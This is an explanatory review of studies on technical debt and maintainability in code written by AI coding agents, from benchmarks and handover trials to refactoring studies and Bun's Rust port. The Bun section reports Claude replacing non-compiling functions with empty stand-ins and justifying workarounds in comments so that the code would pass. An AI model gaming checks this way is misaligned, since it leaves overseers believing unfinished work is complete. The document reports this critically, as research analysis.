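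If old debt made further mistakes more likely, such breakages should become more frequent over the rounds. They did for 12 of the 20 models, a result that could easily arise by chance. The increase in those 12 could also have a cause other than debt. Chen and colleagues suggest that the easy requirements come first and the agents then experiment on the hard ones. For 11 of the 20 models, each breakage affected fewer tests as the rounds went on.

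The benchmark also compares the agents' code with human developers' code on tasks that the agents completed. Fifteen of the 20 models beat the human developers on a score from Pylint, which mainly checks conventions such as naming and line length. All 20 did worse on the maintainability index, which takes complexity into account, although their changes were shorter. But the human developers had wider goals than passing a particular set of tests, and some of their extra lines may belong to features that the agents never had to build.

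In tests by Chen and colleagues, every company's newer models scored higher than its older ones, with the largest gains among models from 2026. The main score measures how many of the target tests pass over time, with more weight on later rounds. A model can raise its score by breaking less code or repairing it faster, either of which would slow the accumulation of faults.

### Anthropic's C compiler

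Agents also had trouble keeping old functions working in a program far larger than those in SlopCodeBench. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment Carlini ran at Anthropic in early 2026. He had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Each agent picked a task, merged its changes into the shared code and began again in a fresh session with no memory of the last. After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system's kernel and passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

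The nearly 500,000 added lines that Liu and colleagues counted in this repository may include replaced code, tests, documentation and later work.

Near the end of the project, Claude often broke existing functions when it added features. Carlini then built a continuous-integration system that tested new commits more strictly and kept them from breaking working code. He had found that the agents would solve whatever problem the tests defined, so the tests had to be nearly perfect. Agents in SlopCodeBench don't have this kind of protection.

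It is unclear how completely the new system worked. Listing the finished compiler's limitations, Carlini writes that he tried hard to fix several of them but didn't fully succeed, and that new features and fixes frequently broke existing functionality. He took this as a sign that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. He doesn't say how often breakages occurred before and after the new system, or how a human team would have fared. Human developers also break things when they add features to a large compiler, which is why they were using continuous integration long before coding agents existed.

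Carlini also found that the agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so he assigned one agent to merge duplicates and another to improve the overall design. He judged the code reasonable but still nowhere near what an expert in Rust, the language the agents used, would write.

Poor architecture is probably not the main reason for the breakages. A review of the project's full history, published by the software company Modular, found a classic compiler structure from the first major commit, with good design documents for the main parts. Universities teach a standard compiler design, so the agents could choose a suitable structure at the start, unlike an agent that builds a Python search tool without knowing that the tool must later support five more languages. Changes still broke old functions once the program was large. This fits the SlopCodeBench correlations, in which program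 length predicted failure better than erosion did.

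## What AI-written code costs the next developer or agent

To test whether existing debt slows the next change or adds faults to it, an experiment has to set the same task on different versions of the code. In the main trial with people, developers extended AI-assisted code about as quickly as code written without AI, which is the best evidence so far against the view that AI-assisted code slows the next developer. Agents, by contrast, usually did somewhat worse on agent-written code, though messy structure seems to explain little of the difference.

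### A handover between developers

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, ran a two-phase experiment on RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,500 lines, with 151 volunteers, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a search by time, producing 39 solutions with an AI assistant and 37 without one. In the second phase, 75 other developers added a search by cost to these solutions. The researchers randomly assigned 40 of them to AI-assisted code and 35 to unassisted code, and asked all of them to work without AI.

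One outcome measure was CodeHealth, a score that the Swedish company CodeScene sells as part of its code-analysis software. Markus Borg, who led the trial, works for CodeScene. A file with no detected code smells scores 10, and each smell lowers the score toward 1. The software checks for more than 25 smells, such as deep nesting, duplicated code and functions with many branches. A project's score is the average over its files, weighted by size. CodeScene calls a file healthy if it scores 9 or more. But the researchers made the score stricter about branches and nesting for the trial, so a score of 8.4 here doesn't mean the code was poor by the usual standard.

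| Result of the second phase | Built on AI-assisted code | Built on unassisted code | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 min | 173 min | −37 min (−90 to +38) |
| Mean CodeHealth | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median share of lines run by tests | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Mean self-rated productivity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.1 (−0.4 to +0.1) |

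None of these differences is statistically significant. The estimate for completion time is so uncertain that AI-assisted code could have slowed the second developers by up to 38 minutes, or 22% of the 173-minute median. A 50% slowdown, as in the example on Fowler's website, is unlikely here, but 10% or 20% would fit the data.

Borg and colleagues aimed for 128 people in the second phase of the trial but had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. About half of participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates, and some people spent hours setting up Java. In a separate analysis, the researchers estimated a 76% probability that a habitual AI user's assisted code made the next developer faster. This fell to about 38% when they started from a pessimistic assumption about AI, so the speed data are inconclusive.

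Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase finished, so if AI-assisted code was hard enough to extend that people gave up, that would not show up in the trial's results. There is no sign that this happened, since similar shares of both groups finished. The researchers invited about three people to extend each first-phase solution. Of the roughly 117 invited to extend AI-assisted code, 40 finished, compared with 35 of the roughly 111 invited to extend the rest.

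Developers in the first phase used AI only if they preferred to, so the groups were not randomized. The AI group included more Java beginners, which should have made its code look worse, if anything.

### Little extra debt to pay interest on

Before anyone extended them, the AI-assisted solutions had an average CodeHealth of 8.3, about the same as the 8.4 for the unassisted ones. AI users introduced duplicate code more often, in nine of 39 solutions compared with four of 37. The trial therefore suggests that these developers added little extra debt when they used AI, but it doesn't show that debt is harmless. Its results are compatible with the Cursor study, which linked complexity to slower later work.

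The trial also provides some evidence on how the first developer's code affects what the second developer writes. In seven of the 40 solutions built on AI-assisted code, the second developer introduced an overly complex condition, typically by adding a cost check to one that already covered the search text and the time. This happened in only one of the 35 solutions built on unassisted code. But developers who built on unassisted code more often passed long lists of basic values between functions (nine solutions compared with three).

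Adding up the paper's averages for all smells gives a mixed result:

| Smells per solution in the second phase | Built on AI-assisted code | Built on unassisted code |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Removed | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Made worse | 0.68 | 0.37 |

People who inherited AI-assisted code introduced fewer new code smells and removed more old ones, but they also made existing smells worse more often, usually by adding branches to a function that already had many. There were too few solutions to draw firm conclusions, but the results don't suggest that AI-assisted code started a cycle of declining quality.

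### Why agents' code may fare differently

The developers in the first phase stayed in charge of their code. They worked between October 2024 and January 2025, mostly with GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. Borg and colleagues saw no case of anyone handing the entire task to an autonomous agent. One Cursor user compared the AI to an experienced but lazy partner who "sometimes gives hacky answers." That user kept pushing it toward better code, which doesn't happen when nobody reads what an agent writes.

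The participant who came closest to working with an agent let the AI do most of the work and supervised it like a new colleague. The resulting solution had a CodeHealth score of 9.12, the highest in the first phase, and its tests covered 98% of the lines. This is a good sign for supervised agents, but nobody in the second phase completed an extension of it, so the trial doesn't show how easy the solution was to build on.

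The task was also small. One participant thought the code changes in the second phase took less than five minutes, and another needed fewer than ten lines. The program had only 2,500 lines, so it had little architecture to damage, and a developer could find a duplicate function fairly easily. The study included only one handover, whereas agents in SlopCodeBench extended their programs up to seven times. Borg and colleagues themselves warn that AI could bloat codebases even if each file is easy to read, and that developers could lose their understanding of the code.

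No 2026 trial appears to have asked people to extend code written by autonomous agents, and field records are a poor substitute. Sawada and colleagues found that many later changes to agents' files added features, and they suggest that the agents' first versions may not have covered all the requirements. If so, people had to finish the work, which is a different problem from working with code that is hard to change.

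### Agents building on agent-written code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, ran a similar handover with agents in both roles. They started from 1,377 tasks in four coding benchmarks and prepared each one as follows:

1. They deleted the contents of the functions involved and had an agent rewrite them from a description.
2. They kept the agent's version only if it passed all the tests of existing behavior and did not already solve the benchmark task.
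3. The same model then attempted the benchmark task twice, once on the agent's version and once on the original human code.

The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when the model worked on agent code instead of human code:

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
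| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on code written by agents than on code written by humans in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Some of the differences are tiny, and the FeatBench comparison covers only 16 tasks, so one task changes its result by about six points. The overall pattern is more convincing. In the 454 cases where a model solved the task on only one version of the code, it was the human version 64.3% of the time. If authorship made no difference, that share should be close to half.

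Length and complexity, the usual measures of messy code, did not explain the gap. The agent's version was no more likely to cause a failure when it was longer or more complex than the human one. But when the agent had changed how the code checks its input or handles errors, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high as when it had not (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92).

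As a hypothetical example, suppose the developers' code reads a tax rate from a settings object in the first way below, and the agent rewrites it in the second:

```python
rate = settings.tax_rate
rate = getattr(settings, "tax_rate", None)
```

Both lines work if the rate exists. If it doesn't, the developers' line raises an error, and the agent's line silently sets the rate to `None`. The next task is to show the user a clear message when the rate is missing. An agent can do this in the developers' version by catching the error, but the same edit does nothing in the agent's version because no error occurs. The difference may do no harm until someone builds on the code.

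This helps explain an apparent conflict with Pan and colleagues, who found no such disadvantage when the inherited code passed all earlier tests. All the agent code in this experiment had also passed such tests, but agents still did worse on it, perhaps because of behavior the tests didn't check.

These differences are only part of the explanation. A language model judge traced about a fifth of the failures it examined to an input check or error handler that had been changed but was still in the code. In these cases, an old fault may have surfaced without causing the agent to write a new one. Patel and colleagues expect the costs to compound over many changes, but they tested only one further change.

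The comparison may also favor human code for reasons unrelated to its quality. The developers wrote the benchmark's tests for their own code, so a different but equally reasonable version could fail them. Another programmer's rewrite from the same description might also fail, but the experiment did not include one. If the models had memorized any of the human fixes, as in OpenAI's audit, those fixes would also fit the original code best.

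### Breakages when models refactor unhealthy code

*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that agents can cope with messy code, even though complexity didn't explain those failures. The researchers took 5,000 correct Python programs from programming competitions, each 60 to 120 lines long and with at least one code smell. Half had a CodeHealth score of 9 or more, and half scored lower, which the researchers classed as unhealthy. They asked each model to refactor the programs for maintainability, then ran the competition's tests and counted a change as broken if any test failed.

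| Model | Broken, healthy code | Broken, unhealthy code | Extra risk in unhealthy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.3% | 27.9% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% | 31% |
| GLM-4 32B | 39.9% | 50.0% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% | 34% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5% | 62.8% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 21% (not significant) |
| Claude Code | 3.8% | 5.2% | 36% (not significant) |

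In a press release, CodeScene (2026) overstates this result by claiming that AI coding assistants increase defect risk "by at least 30 percent" in unhealthy code. In the paper, the five mid-sized models had a 15–30% lower risk in healthy code, so 30% is the top of the range. Expressed as extra risk in unhealthy code, the range is 17–45%. The study measured failed tests after refactoring, which is a narrower outcome than defects in general.

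Borg and his co-author Adam Tornhill, CodeScene's founder and technology chief, have an interest in the outcome because the company sells the score and tools that use it. However, the researchers published their analysis files and openly reported the weak results for the stronger models.

Those weak results don't rule out a similar effect in stronger models. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code on only 1,000 programs because of the cost. For Claude Code, the 36% difference is based on 26 broken programs in the unhealthy group and 19 in the healthy group. The true risk in unhealthy code could be anywhere from a quarter lower than in healthy code to more than twice as high.

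Code may also score as unhealthy because it solves a harder problem. A competition problem with many special cases needs more branches, which lower the CodeHealth score, and it gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Borg and colleagues partly controlled for program length but not for problem difficulty. They found that CodeHealth predicted breakages better than length did, but they had already limited the programs to a narrow range of lengths, which put length at a disadvantage as a predictor. Even with CodeHealth, the predictions were poor. Given one broken and one intact program, their method would rank the broken one as riskier only 54–57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

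The instruction to refactor creates another problem, because unhealthy code has more to fix and so leads to bigger edits. When Claude Sonnet 4.5's changes passed the tests, they raised the score of 82% of unhealthy programs and 58% of healthy ones. Claude Code broke much less, but it often only renamed variables or tidied the layout, and left the score unchanged in most programs. Part of the extra breakage may therefore result from removing more debt.

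The study is indirect evidence of feedback. However, a team with the same tests would notice all of these faults and could reject the change, so the faults would become latent defects only in projects with weaker tests. The study also did not ask models to add features, which is how most software grows.

### The same program in clean and messy versions

A better way to separate the effects of messy code from those of hard problems is to compare clean and messy versions of the same program. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) did this with six codebases in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*. Agents made three clean codebases messier, for instance by duplicating logic and merging small functions into large ones, and cleaned up three messy ones. Both versions in each pair behaved the same according to their tests, but the messier one had about 4 to 45 times as many SonarQube warnings per thousand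 lines.

The researchers then had Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempt 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 runs in total. The task descriptions named no files or functions, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself.

The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so cleanliness made no practical difference to its success. But it used about 8% more input tokens and 9% more output tokens on the messier code (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes). On the cleaner code, it also returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The increase in tokens is small, and its exact size is uncertain because token use varied so much between runs. For a single task on the same version of the code, the run with the most input tokens typically used 2.5 times as many as the run with the fewest.

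The benefit also depended on the kind of cleanup. In the Java library commons-bcel, the messier version had two functions of several hundred lines, each choosing between many cases. The cleaner version split them into named helpers that the agent could find with a text search, and the agent used 35% fewer input tokens on one task there. In genie, a program for managing computing jobs, the cleanup added helpers around the main logic but left that logic unchanged. The agent used 8% more input tokens on one task there because it had more places to read. Overall, the agent used fewer input tokens with the cleaner version on 16 of the 27 tasks designed to test cleanliness.

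Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube and owns three of the codebases. They also chose all the tasks. However, their finding that clean code doesn't help agents succeed is somewhat more credible because it does little to promote SonarQube.

For these tasks, the experiment is evidence against the idea that messy structure alone makes agents fail more often. It provides less evidence about latent defects, because Trivedi and Schmitt built the pairs to behave the same and did not check whether the agent broke other parts of the program. They also didn't run SonarQube on the finished work, so it is still unknown whether an agent that starts with messy code adds more mess of its own.

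## Whether later refactoring removes the debt

If messy code makes an agent use only a few more tokens, a team might reasonably leave the mess for now. The optimistic argument is that agents make cleanup easier and models keep improving, so removing the debt later will take less effort. Somebody must also notice the debt, order the repair and check that the program still behaves as it did. The evidence is strongest on speed, because agents have rewritten a program of half a million lines in 11 days. In ordinary projects, however, they mostly rename and tidy, and refactoring by language models sometimes changes behavior in ways that existing tests miss.

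Even if refactoring gets easier, waiting isn't always worthwhile. In the example on Fowler's website, cleaning up takes five days and the muddle adds two days to every feature. If better models halve the cleanup time within a year, waiting saves 2.5 days, but building two features in that year takes four extra days. Waiting therefore makes sense mainly for code that people rarely change, or code that agents can change with as little extra effort as Trivedi and Schmitt found. It is a poor plan for latent defects, because an easier repair next year doesn't undo the harm they cause before then.

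### What agents change when they refactor

Agents refactor often. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 commits that agents made to 1,613 open-source Java projects. It found 51,412 refactorings using RefactoringMiner, a program that compares code before and after a commit and recognizes 103 kinds of refactoring. The paper also cites Watanabe and colleagues, who found that 24.9% of the Claude Code pull requests in their sample involved refactoring, compared with 14.9% of human ones.

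Horikawa and colleagues say that agents explicitly set out to refactor in 26.1% of the commits, but this is probably too high. They count a commit if it contains a refactoring and its message matches one of 87 patterns, which include "Add", "Fix" and "Chang". A commit called "Add search page" that renames one variable would qualify. The patterns also don't seem to pick out the more thorough cleanups, since matching commits contain 8.3 refactorings on average, compared with about 10 in commits that contain refactorings but have no matching message.

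Most of the changes are small. Renaming variables, parameters, attributes and methods accounts for 22% of the refactorings in the qualifying commits. Extracting a new method from an existing one, a common way to break up a long function, accounts for 3%. The paper classifies 52.4% of refactorings as "high-level", but that term covers any change to how other code refers to something, including renaming a method.

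Human developers refactor in much the same way. In earlier research, 54.9% of their refactorings were high-level by this definition. Sawada and colleagues cite a less favorable study by Ottenhof and others, in which agents mostly made superficial changes such as adding annotations (labels that give tools information about code). In the comparison by Horikawa and colleagues, however, adding annotations to methods was among the most common refactorings for humans but not for agents.

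The reasons for refactoring differ more:

| Main purpose | Agents' commits | Human developers |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 52.5% | 11.7% |
| Readability | 28.1% | 25.7% |
| Reuse | 4.6% | 12.9% |
| Removing duplication | 1.1% | 13.7% |

If the last row is right, agents seldom remove the kind of debt they seem especially likely to add. Only about 38 of the 3,461 classified commits were mainly meant to reduce duplication. But the two columns come from different methods, since a language model labeled the agents' commits and the human figures come from a survey of Microsoft developers. The label "maintainability" is also vague. It caused many of the disagreements when people checked the classification, and it may include some commits that merged duplicate functions. The low figure could also reflect what developers ask for, since they won't ask an agent to remove duplicate code they haven't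 noticed.

To measure the effect on quality, Horikawa and colleagues counted code smells before and after each qualifying commit. The median change was zero, but the average commit removed about 33 smells of the more local kind, such as overlong methods. A few large cleanups must therefore account for most of the removals. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that about as many smells were fixed as introduced.

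Refactorings that changed both a method's interface and its contents had a larger effect, shortening the affected classes by a median of 15 lines and making them slightly less complex. But the researchers did not add up the totals for whole projects, and splitting a class in two shortens the original without necessarily shortening the project.

These results are disappointing compared with what refactoring is supposed to do, but not compared with refactoring before coding agents existed. Horikawa and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 10% of those earlier refactorings removed code smells and more than 30% introduced new ones. The sample is also weak evidence about current agents, because OpenAI's Codex made 89% of the commits and the paper dates from 2025.

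### Whether the code still behaves the same

A refactoring that changes behavior can replace visible debt with a latent defect. Suppose a hotel's program has a function that returns the first room number in a list, skipping empty entries, and a model simplifies it:

```python
# Before
def first_room(rooms):
    for room in rooms:
        if room is not None:
            return room

# After
def first_room(rooms):
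    return next((room for room in rooms if room), None)
```

The two versions give the same result for rooms 101 and 102. But Python treats the number 0 as false, so the new version skips room 0. If no test includes room 0, every test passes.

Differential fuzzing can find such cases without anyone writing a test for them. A fuzzer generates many inputs of the right type, runs both versions of the code on each one and compares the results. The old code serves as the standard, so nobody has to work out the correct answer. Given enough lists of numbers, the fuzzer will probably try one that starts with 0.

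In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) used this method on short Python programs from three coding benchmarks. They asked six language models to simplify each program or make it faster, and to return it unchanged if they could not do so safely. They discarded results that failed to compile or took too long, and ran the rest on 1,000 or 2,000 inputs each. They counted a refactoring as changed if even one output differed from the original program's.

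| Benchmark | Refactorings tested | Behavior changed | Changed but passed existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,507 | 333 | 69 |
| MBPP | 766 | 194 | 42 |
| APPS | 1,265 | 406 | 91 |
| Total | 3,538 | 933 | 202 |

Depending on the model, 19–35% of the refactorings changed behavior, and the existing tests missed about one in five of those changes. If every correct refactoring passed the tests, a team that relied on them would have accepted about 2,800 refactorings, of which 202, or 7%, behaved differently from the original code.

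That 7% is likely too high for current agents. The best of the six models was GPT-4o, from 2024, at 18.6%, and each model had one attempt and could not run anything. In the refactoring trial by Borg and colleagues, Claude Code visibly broke only 5.2% of unhealthy programs. If tests there also missed about a fifth of changes in behavior, another 1.4% of the programs, or about one in 70, would have changed without failing a test. This estimate is rough because it combines two quite different studies, but at that rate a project that refactors hundreds of functions could pick up several latent defects.

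The tests missed about 22% of the changes in both APPS and MBPP, even though APPS has 21 tests per program on average and MBPP has three. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the APPS tests check the same paths through the code. The APPS programs are also more complicated, so they may need more tests.

Some of the differences may not matter, because a fuzzer can try inputs that no user would supply. But agreement on 2,000 inputs doesn't prove that two versions behave the same. The method works best on code that turns an input into an output. It is harder to use on a function that charges a credit card or sends an email, because running it thousands of times could repeat the charge or email each time.

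### Refactoring the same code again and again

Easy cleanup would be less useful if a model kept rearranging the same code every time someone asked. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) tested this in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, using GPT-5.1 on 230 Java files of 50 to 200 lines. They asked the model to "refactor this code for improved readability", gave the result to a fresh session with the same request, and repeated this for five rounds.

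Each round changed less of the code. In the first round, 45% of the lines stayed the same, then 76%, 86%, 89% and 92% in the following rounds. But the researchers took the files from a teaching collection that they chose for its good practice, so little of the code needed improvement. The average file grew from 58 lines of code to more than 73, and the first round removed nearly all comments inside the code. About 8% of the lines still changed in the fifth round, and somebody would have to check those changes.

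The wording of the request also mattered. When Peitek and colleagues asked the model to pay particular attention to names, it was still renaming things in about 20% of lines in later rounds, sometimes switching back and forth. A team that runs a cleanup agent every night with such an instruction could create endless churn.

Peitek and colleagues suggest that the model has an internal idea of an "optimally readable" version and moves the code toward it, but one of their own results counts against this. They also started from copies of the files with all comments removed, which were 98% similar to the originals by their measure. After five rounds, the two versions of each file were only about 87% similar. If the model were moving both toward one best version, they should have stayed close. More likely, the model stops making changes when the code looks tidy enough, and several versions meet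 that standard.

Refactoring rarely broke the code, but later rounds still carried some risk of doing so, even though most of the benefit came earlier. The experiment covered only single files, so it doesn't show whether repeated cleanup would find a second copy of a function elsewhere in a project.

### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

The best evidence that agents can repay a large debt comes from Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust between May 3 and May 14, 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result.

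Bun's Zig code had a familiar kind of debt. Programmers have to release memory themselves in Zig, and Bun's developers kept finding places where the program released it twice, too early or never. They could repair these faults one at a time, but new ones kept appearing. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner estimates that translating the code to Rust by hand would have taken three engineers who knew it a year, with no time for other work, so the team would never have done it that way. The agents' translation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig, not including Sumner's own time.

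The agents translated each file as literally as possible, so the old file specified exactly what the new one should do. He did not ask them for a better design. For each file, one Claude session wrote the Rust version, and two others looked for faults without seeing the first one's reasoning. In one case, the new code compiled and looked plausible, but the two reviewing sessions found that it would release memory while another part of the program was still using it.

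Bun also had an unusually good test suite. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could run on both versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version only after all tests passed on every platform, and he confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any.

Sumner's supervision mattered too. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude began replacing functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins. It also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject code that needed such a justification, and both problems stopped within hours.

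### Defects found after the port

Sumner's post on Bun's website lists 19 known regressions, all since repaired. One came from a check that looks almost the same in the two languages. In simplified form:

```text
Zig:   assert(insert_stale(file) == index)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == index)
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check its position. Zig runs the call in every version of the program, but Rust omits the whole line from the version built for users. The developers' version worked, but live updates failed for some users who were building websites.

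Another regression came from a shortcut that an agent had left to be fixed later. The translated code used a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would set the right number. This lowered the number of file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The lower limit also exposed an old counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

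*Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog* (Sumner, 2026), a pull request merged three weeks after the port, dealt with a list of 2,327 notes of this kind. Some were out of date, but others marked unverified work, small bugs and difficult restructuring. So the port created a good deal of new debt while it removed the old kind. The team cleared much of the new debt quickly because the agents had labeled it, whereas the second centering routine in seaborn had no such label.

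Nineteen regressions is still a low number for a change of this size. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 17, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy. Prisma, which built a hosting service on Bun, ran a script that made the old version use more and more memory until the system stopped it, but memory use stayed flat on the Rust version.

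However, the count dates from July 8, six weeks before the stable release (Bun, 2026), so it leaves out anything that users of the stable version discovered. Bun announced that this release fixes more than 2,900 issues, but that total covers everything since version 1.3.0, and Bun doesn't say how many came from the port. A continuous fuzzer has also led to about 15 fixes in the parts of Bun that read code and data files, though some of those bugs may be older than the port.

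### Why most debt is harder to repay

Few projects could repeat this exercise safely. Dipongkor and colleagues found that existing tests often run none of the lines that agents change. An agent could write more tests before it refactors, but tests based on the code's current behavior will also fail if the agent fixes a mistake in that behavior.

A literal translation is also easier to check than most repairs, because the right answer is whatever the old program did. In the earlier hotel example, once a developer has corrected `nights` but not the second copy, `stay_length`, merging the two functions has to change either the room charge or the city tax. Differential fuzzing would report a difference whichever version the agent kept, but it wouldn't show which one was right. Choosing the right one requires knowing how the city defines a night, and even a better coding model won't have that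 information unless someone has written it down.

For the same reason, the port is weak evidence about poor design. Sumner kept Bun's architecture so his team would still understand the code, and he left most restructuring for later releases. About 4% of the Rust code is still in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't make all its usual checks. Bun will always need some of these blocks because it relies on libraries written in C and C++.

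The port does show that when a team has noticed a debt and can check the repair, the time the repair would take can decide whether the team attempts it. Bun's developers had known about their memory problems for years from crashes and bug reports, but had not attempted a rewrite because it would have taken too long.

### Shore's case for cheaper maintenance

James Shore, in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* (2026), argues that a team whose agents double its output must halve the time it spends maintaining each piece of code, or maintenance will eventually use up the time the agents saved. He assumes that each month of coding requires ten days of maintenance in the first year and five days in every later year. He offers these numbers as a plausible guess and invites readers to substitute their own.

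Suppose a developer has ten days for new code this month. At Shore's rate, a full month of 20 working days creates ten days of maintenance in the following year, so each day's worth of code creates half a day:

| | Code produced, in days of unaided work | First-year maintenance per day's worth | Total maintenance in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 0.5 days | 5 days |
| AI, code costs twice as much to maintain | 20 | 1 day | 20 days |
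| AI, same cost | 20 | 0.5 days | 10 days |
| AI, half the cost | 20 | 0.25 days | 5 days |

In Shore's simulation, a team starts using AI after three years. If its new code takes twice as much work to maintain, its pace returns to the pre-AI level within five months and then drops below that of a team that never used AI. If the maintenance work per unit of code stays the same, the gain lasts 19 months. The team's pace later also drops below that of the team without AI, 50 months after the start according to the graph's axis, or 40 according to a label on the graph.

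If AI-written code needs as much maintenance as the same amount of hand-written code, the outcome is less bleak than Shore makes it sound. At five days of maintenance a year for each month's worth of code, one developer with 240 working days a year can maintain at most 48 months' worth, which leaves no time for anything new. A faster team reaches this limit sooner, so its pace falls sooner, but until then it always has more software than it would have had without AI. Halving maintenance time is therefore necessary to keep up the higher pace, but not to benefit from it. If the code takes twice as long to maintain, the limit falls to 24 months' worth, and the team can end up with less software than it would have built by hand.

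Shore's rule depends on the assumption that agents speed up writing but not maintenance. If a developer with an agent also repairs bugs and updates code twice as fast, doubling output adds no more maintenance time than before, even if the code is no easier to maintain. In general:

added maintenance time = output × maintenance cost per unit / speed of maintenance

All three are relative to work without AI. With output at 2, cost at 1 and speed at 2, the result is 1, the same as before. Shore acknowledges at the end of his article that AI could make maintenance itself more productive. The optimists expect this, so they disagree with him mainly about one number.

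Nobody has measured that number well. Bug fixes grew at the company that He and colleagues studied, but this could mean either that maintenance became faster or that the code needed more of it. Speed probably varies with the kind of debt. It seems very high for work like the Bun port, and much lower where people must first find a duplicate and decide which copy is right.

A team that relies on agents for fast maintenance also depends on keeping them. In another of Shore's simulations, a team gives up AI after two years and immediately loses the extra speed, but still has to maintain all the code it produced. A team might have to give up AI if prices rise or a supplier withdraws a model. Planning to repay debt later with better models carries the same risk, because the code stays in the project even if those models are too expensive to use.
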